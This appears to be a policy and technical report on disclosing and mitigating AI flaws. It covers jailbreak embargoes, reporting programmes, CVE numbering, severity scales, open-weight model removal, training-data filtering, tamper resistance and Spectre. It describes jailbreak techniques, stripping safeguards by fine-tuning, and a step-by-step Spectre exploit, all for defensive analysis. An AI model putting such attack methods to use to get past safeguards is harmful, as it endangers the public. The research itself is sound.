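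Embargoes are also harder to manage when several makers share a flaw. If the finder tells only one maker, the others stay exposed, and any announcement by that maker may prompt attackers to try the technique on the others' models. But telling more people makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak among 12 recipients is about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). The embargo also has to last until the slowest maker has acted, or that maker's users lose its protection.

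Publishing a jailbreak can also help attackers more than publishing a software bug does. An attacker who reads about a bug usually still has to write a program that exploits it. A jailbreak is often just text, so an attacker can use it as soon as someone publishes it in full.

### How much to publish

Finders can tell different people different amounts:

| Recipient | What they can do about the flaw | What they need to know |
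|---|---|---|
| The model's maker | Retrain a classifier or the model, suspend attackers' accounts | The full prompt, the model version and settings, and how often the attack works |
| Other makers | Test their own models for the same flaw | The full technique |
| Businesses that build on the model | Take away permissions, add checks, switch off a feature | What the attack achieves and in which products, but rarely the prompt |
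| The public | Decide how far to rely on the product | That the flaw exists, how serious it is and what the maker has done |

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) handled disclosure roughly this way. It gave the affected companies the prompts and answers for each failure and published a cleaned-up version without the most dangerous details. Only those companies and the paper's reviewers could get the full transcripts. The paper also offered reviewers a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the files that no longer matches if anyone changes them. An auditor can use the code to confirm that everyone received the same evidence, even though that evidence isn't public.

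*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also withheld its exact prompts, but nobody told the companies before publication. The stated reason for not telling them was that the successful approaches, such as presenting a request as academic work, were already well known. Keeping the approaches secret would have achieved little, but the companies could have used the exact prompts to train their classifiers, as Peng and colleagues did with single examples of known jailbreaks.

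The finder can also set a fixed deadline for publication. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT repeat training text. They told OpenAI and published 90 days later, a common interval in software disclosure. A deadline keeps the maker from delaying publication forever, but when it passes, the finder still has to decide whether to publish an attack that works.

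### Telling users as well as makers

The main proposal in 2021, made by Dempsey and Grotto in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, was that companies and government agencies should handle AI flaws under their ordinary disclosure policies. They recognised that machine learning has weaknesses with no known fix, so they aimed to reduce risk, which could mean not using a system at all. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dempsey added that many people might not realise these policies covered AI unless the policies mentioned it.

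*Securing AI*, a CSET paper by Lohn and Hoffman (2022), proposes that disclosure should inform users and their security staff as well as makers, because if the maker cannot repair a system, the people who decide whether and how to use it need to know about the flaw.

A maker might reasonably refuse some repairs. The winning entry in one competition to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples reduced accuracy from 79% to 62%, and altered images still fooled the classifier more than half the time. OpenAI once decided that a bug affecting GPT-3 did not justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. When a maker refuses a repair, users bear the remaining risk, often without knowing it.

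The British government had a policy of not disclosing flaws in software it considered "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw would not make such software secure. Lohn and Hoffman warned that applying the same reasoning to machine learning could leave the users of many more systems uninformed.

Their advice to provide more working attacks has held up less well. They argued that releasing attacks on machine learning was less risky than releasing software exploits because the attacks were unreliable outside the laboratory. This was plausible for a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from cameras, which could fail if a single video frame showed it from the wrong angle. But the advice is poor for jailbreaks, which worked very often in FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5.

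### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues addressed an earlier problem, which is that not all of a model's mistakes are worth reporting. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message isn't very useful, but a report that explains how to get any message past the filter is valuable.

One proposal is to judge each report against the model card, the maker's description of the model's intended uses and limitations. The finder submits inputs and outputs that contradict the card. If the maker rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the maker. Once a report succeeds, the system keeps its examples and reruns them on later versions of the model to catch regressions.

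This plan's weakness is that the maker writes the card. Cattell and colleagues would let makers exclude known problems they do not intend to solve, or cannot solve, within a year. A maker could therefore declare jailbreaks out of scope and reject every report of one. The card would at least give users a written warning, much as Lohn and Hoffman wanted.

In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell described the process as mostly untested. AI Village, a group that runs public exercises in attacking AI systems, tried parts of it at the DEF CON hackers' conference in August 2024. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) says that participants looked for flaws in an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI and wrote reports, which the institute accepted or rejected.

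### One report for several makers

Another workshop in 2024 dealt with flaws that several companies share. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants called for standard reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways to share what finders report. The workshop led to the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025). HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay people who report flaws), took part in the workshop and endorsed the paper in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

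*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could share such reports. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags relevant to them. For example, Meta might receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency might receive every report about cybersecurity.

In 2026 some of the same researchers built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, so a finder who wanted to warn several companies had to enter much the same information in different ways. Only two systems recorded whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients need this to judge how urgent a report is. The researchers found little evidence that AI companies shared reports with competitors.

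A FLARE-AI user first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refers the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise it asks for further details, only six of which are required. It then produces a standard report that other software can process and suggests recipients. The user chooses who receives the report or downloads it, and FLARE-AI does not keep a copy.

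CERT/CC is one possible recipient, and its experts would check the report and, where necessary, arrange disclosure with every affected company. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the tool in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool could spread a warning sooner, but each maker would still have to find its own mitigation.

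### Whether a model can have a CVE number

Companies and researchers disagree about whether a flaw in a model should get a CVE number. NVIDIA argues that it should not in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. Frameworks are the software that loads and runs models.

NVIDIA compares a model to a database. If attackers extract secrets from a database through a badly built website, the flaw is in the website, because the database answered its queries as designed. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model likewise responds as it was trained to, so the application around it should have restricted access or caught the attack. It adds that all models are open to the same families of attack, so users would learn nothing useful from a number assigned to one model. It makes one possible exception, for weights in which someone has planted a hidden behaviour by tampering with the training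 data, because users can then check whether they have the compromised file.

This reasoning works well for EchoLeak, which received its CVE number as a flaw in Microsoft's product. It works less well for a jailbreak that gets past correctly programmed access controls and filters, because the application then contains no error, unless failing to recognise every harmful request counts as one. Models also differ more than the claim that they all share the weakness suggests, since the attacks that often worked on Grok 4.5 all failed on GPT-5.6 Sol.

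NVIDIA also writes that CVE numbers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". But the CVE Program's rules cover vulnerabilities without a fix too, and they do not allow a blanket refusal to assign CVE numbers to flaws in models.

But a flaw still has to qualify as a vulnerability. The definition that Cattell and colleagues quote requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component, which means that someone must be able to read or change something they shouldn't, or stop the component from working. A model that reveals another customer's data could qualify, but one that explains how to make a nerve agent probably would not, because it endangers people without harming its own data or servers.

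Past decisions about CVE numbers give little guidance. An early one, CVE-2019-20634, covers Proofpoint's e-mail filter. The filter revealed its scores, which attackers could use to train a copy of the filter and practise on that copy. The mitigation was to reveal less. In the same period, researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it did not get a CVE number.

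Some security researchers have long been more open to numbering such flaws than NVIDIA is. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) explored what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC, says her colleagues can issue numbers for flaws reported through FLARE-AI, to alert everyone who sells or uses an affected product. The best argument for numbering flaws in models is probably that dozens of products may use the same model, and one number could link a warning about it to all of them.

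### Who accepts reports of jailbreaks

Most AI companies do not invite reports of jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no public way to report any vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among the policies that took a position on each kind of flaw, the numbers were:

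| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies were thus most willing to hear about flaws that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten their own property. They gave several reasons for excluding other flaws. Google said a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI said some problems "cannot be fixed directly". Meta cited problems that testers cannot reproduce consistently, and GitHub accepted a low risk in exchange for usability.

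Google's first reason is sound if a user persuades a chatbot to be rude, but not if the user wants help with a weapon, because the weapon's victims are outside the session. Flaws are hard to reproduce, but testers can report how often they appear. A maker that cannot stop all jailbreaks can still train a filter against a reported one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe the position in August 2026. Both have a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers. They give this picture of the largest companies:

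| Company | Where a finder can report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted participants only, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | A programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, with no such agreement |
| OpenAI | A bounty for the same four kinds of weapons | Accepted participants only, with a non-disclosure agreement |
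| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No way to describe the technique, no promise of action |
| Meta | Excluded from its vulnerability programme | None given |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An e-mail address for safety problems | No promise of a reply |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with partly blacked-out evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

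The non-disclosure agreements make the embargo permanent. Anthropic's forbids participants in the weapons bounty from revealing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without its consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. In Anthropic's cyber programme, by contrast, finders may warn other companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

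Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Google's public position that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, which a disclosure programme would not suit. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this claim for known types of attack, but much less so for attackers who keep adapting.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the agreements cover only harmful outputs and full prompts, and let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want an independent clearinghouse to grade each report, warn all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, and publish how long repairs take. A limited embargo would still apply, so the clearinghouse would have to set an end date even for flaws that nobody could fully repair.

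### Grading a jailbreak

Makers who receive many reports have to decide which to deal with first. In July 2026, after an alleged jailbreak had led the US government to cut off access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four things, the same four as in the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale:

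- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
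- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets 0.

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a level. If capability gain is 0, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. The assessor may raise the final level at their discretion but may not lower it.

Anthropic's example uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used logging library. Suppose a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell in a program's code. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could have found the flaw, the jailbreak would have given attackers a new capability, so it would rate above CJS-0. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if the technique is public and anyone can use it.

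A rival scale gives a different result. Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays for jailbreaks of many companies' models, describes its scoring in 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. The score, from 0 to 10, is

10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F),

where V is the share of tested companies affected, M the share of tested models, R the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works, and F the average quality of the answers. Suppose the Log4Shell jailbreak works on 4 of 5 companies' models, 8 of 10 models and 2 of 4 subjects, with answers of 90% quality. It scores 10 × (0.20 + 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.27) = 7.4.

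CVSS, the usual severity scale for software vulnerabilities, measures harm to the affected system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. This jailbreak harms none of these in the model or its servers, so it would score 0. Log4Shell has the maximum score of 10.

| Scale | The jailbreak in December 2021 | The same jailbreak today |
|---|---|---|
| CJS | Above CJS-0 | CJS-0 |
| 0DIN | 7.4 | 7.4 |
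| CVSS | 0 | 0 |

The 0DIN score shows how widely a technique works, which helps a coordinator decide how many companies to warn. But a jailbreak can score highly even if attackers can already find everything it produces elsewhere. CJS is better for deciding how urgently to act, although assessors have to keep track of what other tools can do. CJS also covers only cyber-attacks, while 0DIN's five standard tests cover drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and copyrighted text.

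Anthropic lists the lack of any near-term mitigation as a reason to raise a jailbreak's level, which makes sense because attackers will be able to use it for longer. The discoverability score may have a less welcome effect. A jailbreak scores lower while its finder keeps it confidential, so a company can lower its apparent severity by persuading the finder to stay silent. The score would also jump if the technique leaked, even though the model had not changed.

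Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale, but object that companies generally grade reports about their own models and have reason to understate how serious the reported flaws are. They propose letting finders appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

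## Dealing with copies of open-weight models

The maker of a hosted model can replace or retire it if it has a flaw. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot change or delete the copies that people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back, with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. The paper reports more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

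Old copies of software also stay in use, but server owners had good reason to install the fix for Heartbleed, because the bug exposed their own data. Some flaws in models also harm the people running them. A business whose model obeys commands hidden in web pages, for example, will want the corrected version. But a person who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep the old version because of its flaw. That copy will not wear out, whereas a phone with a permanent flaw in its start-up code eventually will.

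### How descendants inherit a flaw

Many people alter an open-weight model before using it. If a customer fine-tunes the model, any flaw in the original weights remains unless the fine-tuning happens to counteract it. If the maker later publishes corrected weights, the customer's fine-tuned model stays as it was.

The customer can repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model, which costs as much as it did the first time. A cheaper option is to add the maker's correction, c, to the customer's existing model, giving θ + δ + c, where θ is the original weights and δ is the change made by fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues used the same arithmetic to reduce abusive language. However, c and δ may interfere with each other, so the customer has to test the result as a new model.

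Merging models, which means combining their weights, often by averaging, makes it harder to predict whether a flaw will be inherited. If bad training examples raised a weight by 0.06 in one model and didn't change it in the other, averaging the two equally keeps an increase of 0.03. The flaw may become weaker, disappear or survive almost unchanged, and only testing can show which.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, shows how many derivatives one model can have. Some derivatives are adapters, small sets of extra weights that change what a model produces. In August 2026, Hugging Face's page *Stable Diffusion 1.5*, which covers one component of the model, listed that component among 2,755 adapters of a single base model, apparently Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself. The count leaves out adapters on other websites and fully retrained versions.

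Nobody has a complete family tree of open-weight models. Researchers can test whether two models share an ancestor by comparing their weights, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all the models on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Researchers also have trouble applying existing methods to merged models, which have several parents.

People deliberately make some modified copies less safe than the original. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

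### What a maker can do after release

A maker should still publish a corrected version, with a notice that lists the affected versions and describes what the flaw allows. This protects operators who want to fix the flaw, but they are hard to reach because the maker of an open-weight model generally cannot see who runs it. A business may not even know which model is inside a product it has bought.

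Operators who cannot switch models quickly can add defences outside the weights, such as a safeguard classifier or tighter permissions. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published separate safety models that operators can run alongside the main one. These defences work as they would for a hosted model as long as the operator leaves them on, but someone who wants harmful output can run the model without them.

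A model's licence can forbid harmful uses and require users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, as the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5 does. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably comply, but the model's maker can't enforce the licence against people it can't identify.

The maker, or anyone else with a complaint, can also ask hosting sites to remove the flawed version. The site must then decide whether the complaint is valid. When Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property, the site marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request. Stability AI then withdrew the complaint, according to the Hugging Face discussion *Legal issue(s)*.

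### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its removal

The page later came down for a different reason. In December 2023, Thiel (2023), a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used LAION-5B, an index of more than 5 billion images and captions, to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel wrote that the effects of Stable Diffusion 1.5's training "will be with us for some time to come" (quoted in the AI Incident Database). According to Fortune (2023), the observatory wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering version 1.5 for download.

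LAION, the non-profit behind the index, withdrew it at once and released a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. Cleaning the index did not change models already trained on it. Runway, the company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, did not remove the model until the end of August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

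Copies remained easy to find. A community account on the same website had a replacement page by 7 September, just over a week later. Its download counter showed 2.98 million in January 2025, 3.77 million in April and 2.36 million in November. The counter apparently covers only a recent period, because it fell between April and November. It also counts downloads rather than people, and automated systems may download the same file many times. Even so, the model was clearly still in heavy use more than a year after its removal.

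Other copies were still online in 2026. In June, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offered a file "hash-identical" to Runway's, kept for testing and compatibility. A hosting site could find and block exact copies by their hash, a code computed from the file. But Comfy-Org also offered a version that stores the weights with less precision, which has a different hash even though it should produce almost the same images. In August, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* described another mirror of the deleted page.

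Nobody appears to have forced these copies off the site, so the case does not show how well a determined removal campaign would work. A larger removal elsewhere suggests it would be difficult. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, another model-sharing site, Civitai, announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before deleting the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an archive and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

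A site that removes a model because it is dangerous should do so without advance notice and tell other hosts at the same time. For an ordinary flaw, advance notice is useful because it gives legitimate users time to switch. Removal can make a model harder for casual users to find, but it will not stop anyone who already has a copy or knows where else to get one.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

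Corrections work poorly after release, so the maker of an open-weight model has to do most of the work beforehand. One approach is to prevent the model from learning a dangerous subject at all. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge the model has already learned, but it often only hides it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with text related to biological threats. They built a filter with two stages:

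1. A program checked every document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 specialist documents. About 92% of the main training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those that it rated as likely to contain the unwanted knowledge. This stage can rescue a school biology text that happens to mention pathogens.

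The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the language model. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main training text.

Researchers tested the models on fairly harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no apparent loss compared with the unfiltered model's.

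The more important test was whether someone could put the knowledge back. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the specialist documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a rival safeguard.

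In absolute terms, this is still a small obstacle. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training material might be a greater obstacle than computing power. The test questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to obtain. They did not measure how much material an attacker would need.

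Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore find some of the missing information, although a person could often find the same passage. Adding another safeguard, circuit breaking, reduced the models' ability to use such passages. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

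Filtering training data is better suited to removing knowledge than habits. A model has to learn a technical procedure from a fairly small set of documents, which a filter can remove. It doesn't need such precise knowledge to be rude or obey harmful requests, and other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text sometimes makes a model easier to attack. Filtering is therefore unlikely to prevent flattery or prompt injection. It would also be difficult to use for cybersecurity, where the knowledge needed for attack and defence overlaps.

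O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that they had not trained to hold conversations, and they relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI made a less thorough attempt, which had little visible effect. It filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a lot from the remaining half, but it shows that the details of a filter matter.

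### Making safeguards harder to remove

A maker can also train a finished model so that its safeguards survive later changes. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model to disrupt its own internal activity when it processes harmful text, while keeping that activity normal for other text. Other methods simulate an attacker during training. They repeatedly alter the model to bring out harmful behaviour, then train it to behave well despite the alteration.

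Developers of such methods often report that their models resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the best ones withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. Attackers can also edit the weights, merge in another model or delete parts of the network, and a safeguard trained against one of these attacks may fail against the rest.

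Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering expensive. They doubt that current methods make it expensive enough to matter, since even thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars.

Few developers report trying to make their open-weight models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025, each from a different developer. Six mentioned, at least briefly, removing unsafe training data or taking a similar step. None mentioned training against tampering, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of a deliberately altered version. The other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

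### Fine-tuning a model to do harm before release

Makers usually test whether a model refuses dangerous requests before they release it. These tests are of little use for an open-weight model, because an attacker can train it to stop refusing. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore attacked it as a capable criminal group might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these attacks.

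The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on cybersecurity exercises.

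The biology training raised the model's scores considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity training helped little, and the model failed every simulated attack on a whole network unless the researchers gave it hints.

OpenAI then compared the altered model with o3, a hosted model, and with the open-weight models already available. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. On most biology tests, at least one of the existing open-weight models scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model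 did not reach the High level in either field.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it cannot establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist training data, used simple tools and did not try restoring the filtered-out text through further pretraining. An attacker can also apply better methods to the same weights years later, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw the model.

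A maker can reduce this risk by releasing in stages. It can first run the model on its own servers or give the weights to a small group, and publish the weights only after watching how people use the model. If a flaw appears during that period, the maker can still repair it for everyone.

### How much risk a release adds

Supporters of open weights argue that a release should be judged by what researchers call its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, hosted models and earlier open-weight models. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model takes a great deal away from legitimate users and prevents little harm.

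The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took this approach in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Its conclusion is now mainly of historical interest because the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, but OpenAI used the same reasoning for gpt-oss a year later.

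Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in judging a new model's danger only by comparison with existing open-weight models. Suppose makers agree to release any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous skills. Ten successive releases could then raise the best score by 30 points, even though each one passed. They therefore also recommend an absolute limit on the level of danger.

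How much an open-weight model helps an attacker also depends on the safeguards on hosted models. As long as some hosted models are as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 was, a weaker open-weight model gives an attacker little extra help. If hosted models become much harder to jailbreak, as some have, an open-weight model of the same ability helps more.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best hosted ones. This lag gives governments and companies some warning of what will soon be freely available, but six months is little time to prepare for a biological threat. OpenAI first treated a hosted model as High in biology in July 2025. If the lag held, open-weight models reached similar ability in early 2026, and the reassuring results for gpt-oss do not apply to them.

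The programmer antirez argued in July 2026 that open weights are among the mildest AI risks, partly because closed models can leak too. A model's weights fill only a few terabytes, and one person with access could leak them. That risk is a good reason to guard closed weights and to apply data filtering to hosted models as well, but a weaker reason to publish dangerous weights, since a leak may never happen.

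Open weights also make some flaws easier to find and repair. Outsiders can examine the model's internal activity, retrain it and publish their own correction without the maker's permission. The release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time. If a maker loses interest or goes out of business, users can keep repairing the model.

Operators also decide when to update. A hospital can keep a version it has tested until it has tested the next one, and so avoid regressions that users of a hosted model may have to accept. But each operator has to watch for flaws and install corrections, as with ordinary software.

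## What makers of unpatchable hardware did

Makers of processors and phones have also sold products with flaws they could not remove afterwards. Spectre affects most modern processors, and checkm8 affects older iPhones. The flawed products stayed in use for years, so makers and users had to work around the flaws.

### How Spectre leaks data

A processor works much faster than the memory it reads from. If a program's next step depends on a value in memory, the processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for it. Modern processors avoid most of this waiting through speculative execution, which means they guess what the program will do next, based on what it did before, and carry on. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back.

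It doesn't undo everything, though. Data that it fetched after a wrong guess stays in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed that an attacker can use these leftovers to read secrets. One of their examples needs only two lines of code in the program under attack:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
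```

The first line checks that x is a valid position in a list, much as the fix for Heartbleed checked a message's stated length. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with valid values of x, so that the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
2. The attacker clears the list's size and the second list from the cache, then supplies an x that points far beyond the end of the first list, to a secret.
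3. While it waits for the size, the processor guesses that the check will pass and reads the secret. Suppose the secret is the number 83. The processor then reads position 83 × 256 = 21,248 of the second list, which copies that part of the list into the cache.
4. The size arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards its results. The copy stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 possible positions. Only position 21,248 is fast, so the secret must be 83.

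Strictly speaking, neither the code nor the processor contains a mistake. In slides for a talk on the attack, Kocher asked whether Spectre is a bug and pointed out that every part complies with its specification. For example, the predictor is supposed to learn from the past, and the cache is allowed to keep data. The leak comes from combining features that make processors fast, which is why it affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM in billions of devices.

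Meltdown, a related attack from the same time, was easier to deal with. It relied on a weakness specific to Intel's processors, which let a program speculatively read memory it had no permission to read. Nobody needed that behaviour, and operating systems could block the attack with a patch. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) describes Meltdown-type flaws as tractable and contrasts them with Spectre-type flaws.

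### Defences and what they cost

Google's engineers had to protect Chrome, which runs code from any website a user visits. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) tested several defences in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measured how much each slowed a standard benchmark.

| Defence | What it does | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier at every branch | Holds back later memory reads until the processor has finished the check | 2.8× |
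| Retpoline | Replaces jumps whose destination the processor would otherwise guess | 1.52× |
| Poisoning | Sets memory addresses to zero after a wrong guess at any of several kinds of check | 19% |
| Array masking | Does the same only for positions in lists | 10% |

Array masking multiplies the requested position in a list by 1 if it is valid and by 0 if it is not. If a list has 16 entries and an attacker asks for position 5,000, the program calculates 5,000 × 0 = 0 and reads the first entry, even if the processor has wrongly guessed that the position is valid. In normal use the multiplication changes nothing, so it looks like wasted work. One V8 engineer wrote an optimisation that accidentally removed these protections.

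Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that software alone could not end this class of attack. They argued that any shortcut based on past activity makes some operations faster than others, so timing them reveals something about that activity. Giving programs a less precise clock does not solve this, because an attacker can amplify a tiny difference until even a poor clock detects it. Each software defence also covers only certain kinds of guess. They wrote that variant 4 of Spectre "defeats everything we could think of." In this variant, the processor guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier write, and may therefore fetch an outdated value. Defending against it would mean assuming that a program might not see what it had just written.

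They therefore assumed that hostile code could read all the memory of the process it runs in. A process is a running program with its own separate memory. Chrome moved to site isolation, which puts different websites in different processes to keep a malicious page from reading other sites' data. This relies on the hardware to keep processes separate, and later attacks have sometimes defeated that separation too.

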